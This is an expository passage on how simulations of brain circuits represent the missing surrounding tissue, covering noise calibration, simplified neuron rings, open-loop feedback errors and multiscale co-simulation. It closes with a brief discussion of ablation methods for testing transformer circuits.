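The whisker comparison is only partly a test of the model, because the researchers also used the whisker data to choose which of the 72 combinations of settings to keep. Most combinations failed, so success was not automatic. But the criteria were fairly loose, allowing a response to start up to 10 milliseconds later than in the animal, for instance. And since the model excludes the whisker area, it can only be expected to match the general pattern of such responses.

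The combinations that passed had values of P between 0.1 and 0.5. Earlier experiments had put the true rates at 0.1 to 0.3 times those measured with electrodes. This agreement is more informative because the whisker criteria concerned the timing of the response, not the average rate. The researchers chose P = 0.3 for their later experiments.

In the layer 4 experiment, the researchers had to adjust the simulated light until it lowered the voltage of layer 4 cells by about 10 millivolts, as in mice. They did not adjust the effect on layer 2/3, which the experiment measured. They then left the layer 4 cells active and removed only their direct connections to excitatory cells in layer 2/3. The result was almost the same, which suggests that layer 4 strengthens these responses directly rather than through inhibitory cells. No current technique can remove only those connections in an animal.

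The last test in the table shows that noise suited to a smaller model can be too strong for a larger one. When Isbister and colleagues expanded their model from seven columns to the whole area, they kept the old injection but added longer connections between regions, which gave each neuron about 45% more internal synapses on average. The injection had been standing in for some of those connections, so the model now received part of its input twice. Rates stayed on target in some regions but rose to 30–35% of the recorded rates in others, where the target was 25%, and at P = 0.3 the whole network burst.

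### Errors that calibration can hide

The main objection to a calibrated surround is that it can compensate for mistakes in the component. Suppose that a population needs a total excitatory drive T to fire at the target rate. In the real tissue, connections inside the piece supply an amount N. The model's connections contain an error and supply N + e. Calibration then sets the injection J to

J = T − N − e

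The firing rate is right whatever the value of e. Real neurons do not simply add up their input, but the same problem applies to them. The error can reappear when a researcher studies something that depends only on the internal connections, such as how a signal travels from one layer to another.

Isbister and colleagues' original model, for example, used the overlap rule for inhibitory cells, as the earlier whisker simulations did for thalamic axons. Electron microscope images of mouse cortex later revealed more specific rules. One class of inhibitory cells mostly contacts other neurons near the cell body, and another mostly contacts other inhibitory cells. The team built a second version with these rules and adjusted its synapses so that individual connections were as strong as before. The firing rates still changed, and the researchers had to recalibrate the injected conductance to restore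 them.

After calibration, both versions had the same target rates, so a researcher could not use those rates to tell which wiring was better. But with the new wiring, responses to a whisker movement were stronger in layer 2/3, slightly weaker in layers 5 and 6, and later in every layer.

But the size of the correction is also informative. In the second version, the inhibitory populations needed more injected excitation, while most excitatory populations needed about as much as before. The increase was related to the number of additional inhibitory synapses each population received. The calibration had hidden the wiring's effect on the rates, but comparing the two sets of injections reveals it.

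This reply is strongest when there is an independent estimate of what J should be. Isbister and colleagues made one by assuming 1.1 excitatory synapses per micrometre of dendrite and subtracting the synapses already in the model. Populations with more missing synapses needed more injected conductance, and the correlation was strong. On average, the injections also differed about five times as much between populations as between settings for the same population. This would be surprising if the noise were mainly correcting unrelated errors in the model.

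However, the comparison only covers differences between nine populations. A different assumption about synapse density would change the slope of the relation but not the correlation, and nobody knows exactly how much conductance each missing synapse should contribute. The comparison would therefore not reveal an error that affected all populations in proportion.

The rewired model also complicates the interpretation because its inhibitory cells needed more external excitation. The new rules concern inhibitory connections, so they should not change the number of missing excitatory synapses. If the new wiring is correct, those cells should receive more or stronger input from distant regions than the first version implied, which anatomists could check. Without that check, the larger injection could equally mean that something else in the rewired model is wrong.

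### A ring of simpler neurons

Replacing missing cells with noise makes no distinction between those in a distant region and those just across the cut. The Allen Institute models the mouse's primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Its models represent nearby cells with a ring of much simpler neurons around the detailed ones.

A neuron at the edge of a cut-out piece has lost many of its neighbours, so it receives less input than one in the middle and may behave differently for no biological reason. To prevent this in an earlier model of layer 4 alone, Arkhipov, Gouwens and colleagues placed 35,000 simple neurons around 10,000 detailed ones (*Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico*, 2018).

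The later model, described in *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations* (Rimehaug, Stasik and colleagues, 2023), covers all layers. It is a cylinder with a core of 51,978 detailed neurons and a ring of 178,946 simple ones. The core has a radius of 400 micrometres and the ring is 445 micrometres thick, so even a detailed neuron at the edge of the core is almost half a millimetre from the outer edge of the model.

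The cells in the ring are leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each has a single voltage that rises with excitatory input, falls with inhibitory input and otherwise leaks back to its resting level. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and the voltage resets. The ring belongs to the same recurrent network as the core, so its cells can react to the core's spikes, which injected noise cannot do. The core's "detailed" neurons have realistic branches but voltage-dependent channels only at the cell body, so they could not produce calcium spikes like those in the whisker neuron's dendrites.

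Whether simple neurons can replace detailed ones depends on the measurement. Arkhipov and colleagues rebuilt their whole layer 4 model from point neurons. The new version reproduced the main trends of the detailed one but agreed less well with the numbers from experiments. The agreement improved when the synapses acted over time instead of instantaneously. This suggests that a ring of point neurons can give the core roughly the right activity, though the amount or timing of that activity could still be wrong. The institute's Brain Modeling ToolKit makes such comparisons easier because it can run the same network files with either type of neuron (Dai, Gratiy and colleagues, 2020). The point version ignores where on the dendrites each synapse sits.

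The model still needs input from outside the cylinder. Visual signals arrive through 17,400 units that represent the thalamus. An earlier version calculated their spikes from the image with a set of filters, but the model's V1 then responded 20–30 milliseconds later than V1 in real mice. Rimehaug and colleagues replaced these with spike trains recorded from 1,263 thalamic neurons. A single Poisson source represents the rest of the brain. It produces 1,000 spikes per second on average and sends them to every neuron. Its rate does not change with the stimulus or with the activity of V1.

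### Comparing currents as well as spikes

Arkhipov and colleagues calibrated their model's connection strengths using only half a second of a moving grating and half a second of a grey screen, then tested it on other gratings, natural images, films and flashes. Rimehaug and colleagues added a different kind of measurement.

An electrode in the cortex records voltages outside the cells as well as spikes. Researchers can use the slow part of these voltages, recorded at many depths, to calculate the *current source density*, which indicates where positive current enters cells (a sink) and where it leaves them (a source). An excitatory synapse produces a sink at its location, and the current leaves through other parts of the same cell. The pattern of sinks and sources therefore depends on where synapses lie on the dendrites, which may be hard to infer from firing rates. The point neurons in the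 ring have no dendrites, so only the core contributes to the simulated pattern.

The researchers used recordings from 44 mice that saw a bright flash. Most of the mice showed a similar pattern. A sink appeared in layer 4 about 40 milliseconds after the flash, and another appeared in layers 5 and 6 at about 50 milliseconds. At about 60 milliseconds, a lasting sink appeared in the upper layers, with a source below it in layer 4. The researchers extracted this common pattern with principal component analysis, and it explained 50.4% of the variation in the mice's averaged responses.

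They compared it with the simulation using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort is the amount moved multiplied by the distance it moves. They first scaled the total sinks and sources to the same size in every pattern, so the strength of the currents doesn't affect the result. They then calculated the distance separately for sinks and sources, across depth and time, and added the two. Finally, they divided the sum by that of the mouse furthest from the common pattern, so a model with a value above 1 is further from that pattern than any of the 44 animals.

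The original model had a distance of 1.84, and its firing rates were too high. Rimehaug and colleagues reduced the excitation of one class of inhibitory cells by 30% and rescaled other connections within V1 until every population's firing rate was within the range seen in the mice, but the distance fell only to 1.26. Someone who had compared only firing rates would have accepted this model, even though its currents were still unlike those of any mouse.

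The lasting sink in the upper layers appeared at about the time higher visual areas were most active. These areas process signals from V1 and send axons back to its upper layers. The researchers therefore added input from the best-studied of them, the lateromedial area. They built a spike train from recordings of 1,823 neurons in that area and delivered it to synapses on the upper dendrites of V1 cells, among other places. The distance fell to 0.41, well within the range for the mice, and the firing rates remained realistic.

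Feedback was only one of the changes behind this improvement. In the same step, the researchers rescaled some inhibitory connections and moved the excitatory synapses on layer 6 cells closer to the cell body, to weaken a sink and source that were too prominent. In separate simulations without connections inside V1, feedback alone produced the lasting sink in the upper layers and the source in layer 4, while thalamic input alone produced neither. These simulations are better evidence for the role of feedback, at least in the model. When the researchers switched off the feedback after 60 milliseconds in the final model, the layer 4 source turned into a sink. Experimenters could test this prediction by silencing higher visual areas in mice at the same moment.

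Adding the feedback also required weakening the Poisson source, which had represented the whole rest of the brain, including the lateromedial area. Keeping it at full strength would have counted that area's input twice. The researchers reduced the source's connections to the affected cells to between 20% and 50% of their former strength. They chose this reduction by hand, together with several other values, to keep the firing rates realistic, so it does not measure how much of the background input had represented feedback.

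The feedback is itself a rough surrogate. All its target cells receive the same spike train, and the model omits feedback from other visual areas. Rimehaug and colleagues say their solution is probably not the only one that fits both the spikes and the currents. Simulating one second of activity takes about 90 minutes on 384 processor cores, so an automatic search for alternatives would have taken too much computing time.

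## What changes when the surround cannot respond

The feedback that Rimehaug and colleagues added to their model of V1 is a fixed spike train. It would arrive unchanged even if the simulated V1 fell silent, so the loop between V1 and the higher visual areas is open. Injected noise and the point neurons around the whisker neuron also don't respond to the component they drive. Matching the statistics of such inputs more closely to recordings makes them more realistic, but an input with the right statistics can still make the component behave wrongly, as a very small model shows.

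### A minimal model of feedback

Let r be the activity of a component, measured as a deviation from its average. The component receives random input n, which has variance s and doesn't depend on r. The surround responds to r with inhibition of strength g:

r = n − g · r, and therefore r = n / (1 + g)

The variance of r is s/(1 + g)². If g is 4, this is 0.04 s, so the feedback removes 96% of the variance.

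Now suppose that a researcher cuts the loop and replaces the feedback by a signal q, which has the same variance as r but is independent of n:

r = n − g · q, with variance s · (1 + g²/(1 + g)²)

If g is 4, the variance is now 1.64 s, which is 41 times too large. Nothing is wrong with q on its own, but real feedback rises and falls with n and cancels most of it, while an independent signal is as likely to add to n as to cancel it. The substitute therefore acts as a second source of noise. Leaving out the feedback would give a variance of s, which is closer to the correct value.

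Replaying the original r moment by moment, together with the same n, would give the right variance but the wrong response to an intervention. Suppose a researcher adds a small constant push p to the component's input. In the closed loop, r becomes (n + p)/(1 + g), so the activity shifts by only p/5. With replayed feedback, it shifts by the full p because the feedback does not react. A surrogate surround can thus have realistic values and relations and still overestimate the effect of an intervention fivefold. The backup heads in GPT-2 similarly counteracted an intervention.

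Both errors depend on the strength of the feedback:

| Feedback strength g | Variance, closed loop | Variance, independent substitute | Error in variance | Error in the effect of a push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 s | 1.01 s | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.44 s | 1.11 s | 2.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 1 | 0.25 s | 1.25 s | 5-fold | 2-fold |
| 4 | 0.04 s | 1.64 s | 41-fold | 5-fold |

Excitatory feedback reverses the direction of the errors. If the surround returns +0.5 r, the closed loop doubles both n and any push, so the variance is 4 s. An independent substitute gives a variance of only 2 s and does not amplify the push.

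### Cutting the loop in a simulated network

In *Decorrelation of neural-network activity by inhibitory feedback*, Tetzlaff, Helias and colleagues (2012) studied this effect in networks of neurons to explain why neighbouring cortical neurons can fire almost independently although they share many inputs. In a random network of 10,000 neurons with a 10% chance of each possible connection, any two neurons share an average of 100 presynaptic cells. These shared inputs should make the two neurons fire together.

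Their simplest model is a version of the equation above that includes time:

r(t) = ([−w · r + x] ∗ h)(t)

Here r is the average activity of a population of inhibitory neurons, x is the average external noise, and w is the total strength of the feedback. The operation ∗ h smooths the input over time, because neurons cannot follow very fast changes. The researchers compared the power of the activity, meaning its variance at a given frequency, with the loop closed and with an independent substitute for the feedback:

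closed-loop power / open-loop power = 1 / (w² · |H|² + |1 + w · H|²)

H describes how well the population follows fluctuations at that frequency. For very slow fluctuations H is 1, and a feedback strength of 4 gives a ratio of 1/41, as before. For very fast fluctuations H approaches 0 and the ratio approaches 1, so cutting the loop makes no difference. The ratio does not depend on the amount or spectrum of the external noise.

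In one illustration, Tetzlaff and colleagues made the substitute from the closed-loop activity by shifting each of its frequency components by a random phase. The substitute kept the original power at every frequency but no longer had any relation to the external noise. When it replaced the real feedback, the fluctuations became larger than with no feedback.

They then simulated networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, first with the feedback intact. For comparison, they cut the feedback by replacing the input from each presynaptic neuron with an independent Poisson spike train. The connections, synaptic strengths, external noise and average firing rate stayed the same. The spike trains of individual neurons also had almost the same statistics in both versions, so recording one neuron at a time would have revealed little difference. But cutting the feedback increased the power of slow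 fluctuations in the population's activity more than tenfold in a network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and more than a thousandfold in a purely inhibitory one.

The reason is again that weak correlations add up across a large population. In the linear model of an inhibitory network with N neurons, the feedback gives each pair a correlation of

ρ = −(1 − 1/(1 + w)²) / N

For 10,000 neurons and a feedback strength of 4, the pairwise correlation ρ is about −0.0001, far too small to detect in a recording of two cells. But the variance of the population's summed activity contains the factor 1 + (N − 1) · ρ, which is 0.04 here. The negative correlations remove 96% of the variance, and using independent spike trains restores it.

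In networks that also contain excitatory neurons, correlations are typically positive but differ between pairs. In the networks that Tetzlaff and colleagues studied, pairs of excitatory neurons are the most strongly correlated, pairs of inhibitory neurons the least, and mixed pairs lie in between. With this pattern, the shared fluctuations in a neuron's excitatory and inhibitory inputs largely cancel each other. A surrogate surround that gave all pairs the same average correlation would lose this cancellation.

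### Which features of the feedback matter

To find out what a substitute must preserve, the researchers recorded the spikes of an intact network, altered them, and sent them to a second population of identical neurons with no connections among themselves.

| Substitute for the feedback | What it preserves | Slow fluctuations in the second population |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded spike trains, swapped among neurons of the same type | Activity of the excitatory and inhibitory populations at each moment | Almost unchanged |
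| Recorded spike trains, swapped among all neurons | Total activity at each moment | About ten times the original power |
| New random spikes that follow the recorded rate of each population | Changes in each population's rate, but not its exact spike count | Much larger |
| New random spikes at a constant rate | Average rate only | Much larger, by about the same amount |

The first result is encouraging for simplified surrounds because it means that a substitute doesn't need to reproduce which neuron sent which spike, though it must still reproduce the exact activity of each population over time. Random spikes that follow the recorded rate come close, and the power spectrum of the resulting input was barely distinguishable from the original. But each random draw adds a little noise, with no counterpart elsewhere in the input to cancel it.

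This matters for the simulations of the whisker neuron, which draw every presynaptic cell's spikes independently from recorded average rates. Even if a method such as NeuroPaint recovered a missing area's activity perfectly on each trial, converting that activity into independent random spikes would add the noise again.

The third substitute, spikes that followed the changing rate, did work at some frequencies. Networks with slower synapses and longer delays had a peak in their activity at about 25 hertz, which was missing when the researchers used random spikes at a constant rate. The third substitute restored the peak to its correct height, but slower fluctuations were still much too large.

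Tetzlaff and colleagues apply their conclusion to the common practice of modeling a local network in detail and representing the rest of the brain by Poisson spikes. Other areas respond to the local network, so leaving out these loops could lead to qualitatively wrong predictions. The argument is sound, and the thousandfold increase in their simulations shows what can happen, but it does not estimate the error in such models. The simulations cut every connection within the local network, whereas models such as the V1 cylinder keep those connections and leave out only the loops through distant areas, which are certainly slower and may be weaker.

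### Shared input from outside

In those simulations, each neuron received independent external noise, whereas real neighbouring neurons receive some of their input from the same distant cells. Helias, Tetzlaff and Diesmann (2013) extended the theory to include this shared input in *The correlation structure of local neuronal networks intrinsically results from recurrent dynamics*, using binary neurons, which are either active or inactive.

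Their network had 8,192 excitatory and 8,192 inhibitory neurons. Each received about 1,600 inputs from an external population, and the researchers varied the amount of shared input by changing the size of that population. At one extreme, the external population had only about 1,600 cells, so every neuron received the same signal. The neurons would then have been perfectly correlated without connections inside the network, with a covariance of about 0.25, but with those connections the covariance was on the order of 0.0001.

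Changing the amount of shared input shifted the correlations of all pairs about equally. The differences between excitatory, inhibitory and mixed pairs came from the network itself. Helias and colleagues found a similar pattern even when they replaced the external population with a constant input of the same average.

The external population in this model is an open-loop surround, since it receives nothing from the network. The result suggests that a component with strong internal feedback can tolerate some errors in its external input. This partly addresses the concern about the large cortex model, in which every neuron receives independent noise. Even if the missing shared input had been included, the model's internal connections might have suppressed much of it.

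But this uniform shift occurs when excitatory and inhibitory neurons receive external input with the same statistics. The theory also describes a steady state. Input that arrives mainly in one layer, as feedback from higher visual areas does, could have more specific effects. A study that depends on the overall level of correlation would also need the right amount of shared input, even if the model got the differences between cell types right without it.

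A component's internal feedback suppresses signals as well as noise. Barta and Kostal (2024), in *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission*, simulated 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory spiking neurons, roughly the number in a small part of one whisker's column. Strengthening the connections among the neurons made their activity less correlated, but it also lowered their *gain*, which is how much their firing rises for a given increase in input. The push in the minimal model was damped in the same way.

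They also found an exception to the rule that inhibitory feedback reduces variability. When the neurons shared hardly any external input, stronger internal connections could make the total activity more variable relative to its average. The neurons then needed more excitatory input to fire at the same rate, and this extra input was noisy. Because the feedback had so little correlation to remove, the added noise could outweigh the benefit. The minimal model doesn't predict this because it treats n as fixed.

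### When an open loop is good enough

Many questions concern only how a component converts inputs into outputs. An open loop suits these because it lets the researcher control the input without interference from the surround's reactions. Bast and colleagues answered one such question by deriving a weighted count for the whisker neuron. The count can describe the conversion correctly even if the simulated input differs somewhat from the input in a living rat.

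The input still has to cover a realistic range, since a neuron's sensitivity depends on the input it already receives. In the binary model of Helias and colleagues, a neuron's sensitivity to a small change in input is

S = 1 / (√(2π) · σ) · exp(−(μ − θ)² / (2σ²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the input and θ is the threshold. For a neuron whose average input is at the threshold, doubling σ halves the sensitivity. A surrogate surround that makes the input too variable can therefore change the very conversion that the researcher wants to measure.

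An open loop is also harmless if the component has little effect on its own input. The strength g describes the whole round trip, so it is small if either the component barely affects the surround or the surround's reaction barely affects the component. With g = 0.01, cutting the loop changes the variance by about 2% and the effect of a push by 1%.

This probably applies to a single whisker neuron, which is only one of the thousands of cells that provide input to any other neuron, but not necessarily to all pyramidal tract neurons together. In the linear model of Tetzlaff and colleagues, the total feedback strength is the number of connections onto each neuron multiplied by the strength of one connection. A thousand connections with a strength of 0.004 each add up to 4, the value that led to the 41-fold error.

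Losing the weak negative correlations also matters less for one neuron than for a population. Suppose a neuron receives input from 1,000 of the 10,000 cells in the inhibitory network described above. With N = 1,000, the factor 1 + (N − 1) · ρ is about 0.90. Independent spike trains would therefore make the variance of this neuron's input about 11% too large, while the variance of the whole population's summed activity would be 25 times too large. This calculation covers only the correlations that the network's own feedback creates. The positive correlations that experimenters have found between neighbouring cells in mice could affect a single neuron much more.

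An open loop can also be acceptable over short times or for fast fluctuations. A component's output cannot affect its input until the signal has travelled through the surround and back. For the same reason, the text a language model generates cannot affect the token it is currently computing. In the linear model, the error shrinks gradually as fluctuations become faster. If the feedback strength is 4 and a simple filter limits the population to fluctuations below about 100 hertz, the error in power falls from 41-fold for very slow fluctuations to 21-fold at 100 hertz and 1.4-fold at 1,000 hertz.

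Bast and colleagues counted whisker responses within 25 milliseconds of the touch. The neuron's first spike in this period cannot depend on its own effects, so an open loop is well suited to predicting whether and when the neuron responds. The recorded rates already include the average effect of pyramidal tract neurons on the surrounding cells under these conditions.

Neighbouring cells could respond in time to affect later spikes, because 25 milliseconds is long enough for signals to pass between them several times. In the simulations by Tetzlaff and colleagues, a spike took at most one millisecond to reach the next neuron, although slow synapses spread its effect over a longer period. For these local loops, the better defence of the whisker simulations is that one neuron has little influence. Loops through distant areas take longer. In the mouse visual cortex, the current sink that Rimehaug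 and colleagues linked to feedback from higher areas appeared about 20 milliseconds after the first response. If the delay in the whisker area is similar, such feedback would arrive too late to affect most of the response.

Even a response too fast for feedback to affect starts from a state created by slower activity, which feedback has had time to shape before the touch. Feedback suppresses slow fluctuations in this activity most strongly. The simulations replace the activity with independent spikes at constant average rates, so the simulated neuron may be closer to its threshold, or further from it, than a real neuron would be when the touch arrives.

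Speed also does not justify using an open loop to predict the effects of silencing other cells, as Egger and colleagues did for layer 6. In the rats, muscimol had silenced part of the cortex before the whisker moved, so the remaining cells had time to adjust. Their adjustment would not have to pass through the recorded neuron, so it could be large even if that neuron has almost no influence on its surround. The reason to trust the simulation on this point is that the rat experiments confirmed its prediction.

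## Coupling detailed and simplified simulators in both directions

The V1 model has a closed loop between its core and the ring of point neurons, but not between the core and distant areas. *Co-simulation* extends the loop to the whole brain. One program simulates a single brain region neuron by neuron, another simulates the average activity of the other regions, and the two exchange signals as they run.

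The second program is often The Virtual Brain (TVB), an open-source simulator. It represents each brain region by a *neural mass model*, a few equations for the average activity of a large group of neurons. A map of the brain's connections, or *connectome*, determines how strongly the regions affect one another, and the lengths of the connecting fibres determine how long signals take to travel between them. Researchers replace one region's equations with a network of individual neurons. This network is the component under study, and the rest of TVB's brain is the surrogate surround.

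Using averages saves a great deal of computation. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a spiking simulation on the scale of the human brain that used more than 18,000 nodes of a supercomputer, while the mouse co-simulations described below can run on a laptop.

### One exchange cycle

Kusch, Diaz-Pier and colleagues (2024), in *Multiscale co-simulation design pattern for neuroscience applications*, connected TVB to NEST, a simulator for networks of point neurons. NEST simulated CA1, a part of the hippocampus, on both sides of a mouse brain, with 8,000 excitatory and 2,000 inhibitory neurons on each side. TVB simulated the other regions. One cycle works as follows:

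1. NEST and TVB each simulate their part of the brain for the same short interval.
2. A transfer program collects the spikes from CA1, counts them in a sliding time window and converts the count to an average firing rate.
3. TVB treats this rate as the activity of CA1. It reaches each of the other regions after a delay equal to the fibre length divided by the transmission speed.
4. Another transfer program converts the rates of the regions that project to CA1 into artificial spike trains, one for each CA1 neuron.
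5. NEST delivers these spikes to the neurons, and the cycle repeats.

Hater, Courson and colleagues (2026) built a similar loop in *Arbor-TVB*, but they convert the signals differently. They use Arbor, a simulator that can also represent the branching shape of neurons.

### Turning spikes into a rate

A count of spikes in a short interval is a noisy estimate of the firing rate. Suppose 100 neurons fire as independent Poisson processes at 10 hertz each, for a total of 1,000 spikes per second. A 1-millisecond bin contains one spike on average, with a standard deviation of one, or 100% of the average. A 20-millisecond bin contains 20 spikes on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, or 22%. A bin with an average of M spikes has a relative error of 1/√M, so halving the error requires a bin four times as long.

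A longer bin also makes the signal slower. Hater and colleagues replace the bin with a variable C for each neuron, modelled on the calcium signals that experimenters use to track activity:

dC/dt = −C/τ + β · Σ δ(t − t_spike)

Each spike raises C by β, and C then decays with a time constant τ of 100 milliseconds. The average of C over all neurons, multiplied by a scaling factor, becomes the region's activity in TVB.

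The table compares these options for the same 100 neurons. It includes their effect on fluctuations at 6 and 160 hertz because CA1 had rhythms near these frequencies in one of Kusch and colleagues' simulations.

| Conversion | Random error | Average lag | 6 Hz fluctuation remaining | 160 Hz fluctuation remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms window | 100% | 0.5 ms | Almost 100% | 96% |
| 20 ms window | 22% | 10 ms | 98% | 6% |
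| Calcium-like variable, τ = 100 ms | 7% | 100 ms | 26% | 1% |

A larger network makes the choice easier. With 10,000 neurons firing at the same rate, even a 1-millisecond bin contains 100 spikes and has an error of only 10%. The error in a small network is partly artificial, since a real brain region contains far more than 100 neurons.

Hater and colleagues compared binning with the calcium-like variable in a network of 100 neurons. Binning produced abrupt bursts that spread to the regions in TVB, while the calcium-like variable gave smooth activity in both simulators. They chose the smooth version because their neural mass model also changes smoothly, and they set its parameters by trial and error. The choice of conversion therefore changed how the other regions behaved, and no recording showed which version was right.

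### Turning a rate back into spikes

A rate specifies how many spikes to expect, but not which neurons fire together. One option is to draw the spikes from Poisson distributions centred on the rates, as *Brain Modelling as a Service* (2021) describes for another TVB toolbox. If the draws for different neurons are independent, any synchrony within the averaging window disappears.

Suppose that 100 neurons each fire once every 100 milliseconds, all in the same millisecond. Averaged over 100 milliseconds, their rate is the same as that of 100 neurons firing at random at 10 hertz each. A cell that receives input from all of them and needs at least ten spikes within one millisecond to fire would respond to every burst, ten times per second. If the bursts were replaced with independent spikes drawn from the average rate, one spike would arrive per millisecond on average, and at least ten would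 coincide only about once every two and a half hours. A shorter averaging window would preserve the bursts as brief increases in the rate, but the estimate would be noisier.

Kusch and colleagues use a *multiple interaction process*, which generates a common spike train and copies each spike to each neuron with a certain probability. Some spikes therefore reach several neurons at once. The copying probability determines how widely spikes are shared, and it can't be inferred from the average rate that TVB provides.

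Hater and colleagues draw event times at random within each step and send every event to all the neurons in the Arbor network, so neurons with the same connection delay receive it simultaneously. This can impose synchrony even if the sending region had none. They acknowledge that the conversion is ambiguous and leave the choice to the user.

Shared events are faster to send than separate spike trains. Sending separate trains took up most of the communication time in the TVB–NEST system. With more than 20,000 neurons, exchanging data took longer than simulating the neurons.

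Any random draw also adds noise, as it did in the networks of Tetzlaff and colleagues. In a co-simulation, inhibitory feedback that arrives in time can suppress part of this noise.

### How often to exchange signals

Two simulators can each be correct and still produce false dynamics when their signals arrive late. The minimal model of feedback shows why. In that model, r = n − 4r, so an input of n = 1 gives r = 0.2. Suppose that one simulator calculates r, the other calculates the feedback, and each uses the other's last value:

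r(k + 1) = 1 − 4 · r(k)

Starting from zero, r becomes 1, −3, 13 and then −51. The same loop settles at 0.2 if one program solves both parts together, but here each exchange multiplies the error by −4. Real firing rates cannot fall below zero or grow without limit, so a more realistic model would probably oscillate, and a researcher could mistake the oscillation for a brain rhythm.

Real populations also take time to react, which makes a short delay harmless. If r follows its input with a time constant τ and the feedback takes a time d to return, then

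τ · dr/dt = −r + n − 4 · r(t − d)

With τ at 10 milliseconds, this loop settles if d is less than about 4.7 milliseconds. With a slightly longer delay, it oscillates at about 60 hertz. If the real delay were 3 milliseconds and the exchange added another 3, the simulation would oscillate even though the real circuit does not.

The delays between brain regions make this problem avoidable. Hater and colleagues exchange data once per *epoch*, the shortest delay between any two regions. A spike in one region cannot affect another before the epoch ends, so each simulator can run for that long without missing anything. It must then receive all the epoch's events with their correct times, not just the latest value. More frequent exchanges would not improve accuracy, but some signals would arrive late if the interval were longer than an epoch.

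Exchanging data less often also saves time. Kusch and colleagues made their co-simulation up to six times faster by combining the data from several time steps. The method requires a delay, so researchers have to replace any zero delay in the connectome with a positive value, which slightly changes the model. It works better at boundaries between regions, where signals travel along relatively long fibres, than between neighbouring neurons.

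This schedule prevents the delay that the exchange itself would add, but smoothing still slows the feedback. With the calcium-like variable, a sudden change in firing takes 100 milliseconds to reach 63% of its full effect on TVB's input, even if every message arrives on time.

### What the mouse simulations demonstrated

Kusch and colleagues simulated CA1 with three sets of parameters. With one set, the neurons fired asynchronously at a steady average rate, with another they synchronised irregularly, and with the third they fired in regular bursts. The program also calculated the voltages that electrodes inside CA1 and on the brain's surface would record, so that researchers could compare the results with experiments.

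The simulations show that the two programs can exchange signals in both directions. However, the equations for the surrogate surround's average activity assume that input rates change slowly, which is a problem in two of the three cases. Kusch and colleagues warn that the rapid changes during irregular synchrony violate this assumption, and that the model cannot follow the fast part of the regular bursts. Even in a closed loop, the surround can therefore respond at the right time but unrealistically.

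In their performance tests, Kusch and colleagues compared their system with a hypothetical co-simulation in which communication is instantaneous. With fewer than 1,000 neurons, their system was almost as fast. This comparison does not test whether the coupled brain model behaves correctly.

Hater and colleagues simulated a seizure spreading from the left CA1 of a mouse brain. Their model neurons fire steadily at one concentration of potassium outside the cell and produce seizure-like bursts at a higher one. In the main simulation, CA1 consisted of 10,000 point neurons, all at the higher concentration and all connected to one another. The seizure-like activity spread to other regions, including neighbouring CA3 and the entorhinal cortex on both sides. They counted a region as affected if its firing rate stayed at least 10% above baseline for at least 100 milliseconds.

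The simulation cannot explain why a seizure starts, because the researchers chose neurons that already produced seizure-like activity. It is also an easy test of the interface, because the neurons behaved almost identically and averaging them discarded little information. Neurons with branching dendrites appeared only in a separate simulation without TVB.

The pattern of spread is also weak evidence. Hater and colleagues chose the factor that scales Arbor's activity for TVB because it produced patterns similar to those in earlier studies, so the similarity does not independently confirm the result. They state that they have not yet compared the simulation directly with data from mice or humans.

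### Missing validation and the move to human models

The developers of the TVB–NEST system recognised early that a working connection might not be scientifically valid. Kusch, Diaz and colleagues (2020) wrote that their demonstration "misses the theoretical validation of the coupling simulation" in *Co-simulation TVB and Nest multiscale*, a project page dated 25 August 2020 on EBRAINS, a European platform for brain research. The 2024 article did not supply this validation. It describes a general method for connecting simulators and leaves users responsible for making the models consistent across scales.

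Meier, Perdikis and colleagues (2022) later applied co-simulation to the human brain in *Virtual deep brain stimulation*, coupling a spiking model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, to a whole-brain model of average activity. Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from implanted electrodes. According to the conference abstract *Imaging-informed brain simulations predict personalized DBS response* (2025), the earlier model reproduced several plausible effects of the treatment but lacked a link to clinical outcomes. The follow-up study aims to add one by modeling the stimulation in more detail. Successful predictions would support the model as a whole, but other parameters could still be compensating for errors in the coupling.

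Tartarini, Triebkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation framework combining a microscopically detailed point neuron model*, connected a larger spiking network, a NEST model of human CA1, to a TVB model of epilepsy. They reduced the CA1 model from about 5.28 million neurons and 40 billion synapses to 110,000 neurons and 4.3 million connections, which lowered the average number of connections per neuron from about 7,600 to about 39. In the reported test, the TVB model covered only the hippocampus and nearby regions on the right side.

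The software can send signals both ways, but Tartarini and colleagues disabled the path from CA1 back to TVB, so the test ran in an open loop. They plan to enable that path after validating the conversion between the models.

The researchers checked that CA1 neurons fired at the right phase of the seizure activity in TVB, mostly when TVB's signal made input spikes most likely. This confirms that the connection works. But the researchers designed the conversion to produce this relation, so the result does not show that the input is realistic. The simulated activity also resembled published recordings of human seizures, but observations from those recordings had guided the design of the conversion, so this similarity is not an independent test either.

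A stronger test would compare the coupled simulation with one in which every region is modeled in detail. Two or three connected regions of spiking neurons, rather than a whole brain, would be enough to reveal errors in the conversions. Researchers could stimulate one region before and after replacing the others with models of their average activity, and compare the feedback it receives. Kusch, Hater, Tartarini and their colleagues do not report such a comparison.

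## Testing a circuit while the rest of a neural network is ablated

In a transformer, researchers can make the comparison that co-simulation still lacks, because they have the complete detailed system. They use it to test a *circuit*, a small subset of a network's parts that they believe performs a particular task. They keep the circuit running, replace the activations of everything else and measure how much of the original behaviour survives. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write the tested model as

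F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)), for every activation a outside C

Here M is the full model, x is the prompt, C is the circuit and ã is the replacement value. "Do" means the researcher sets the activation directly, whatever the earlier layers computed. The values ã are the surrogate surround, so a high score could come from a good circuit, a helpful surround or both.

### What replaces the rest of the network

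*Zero ablation* sets every outside activation to zero, which may be far from its usual value.

*Mean ablation*, which Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2, replaces an activation with its average over a set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the prompts and keeps information that is the same in all of them. Averaging over unrelated text would therefore have removed information about the grammar of their sentences as well as the names.

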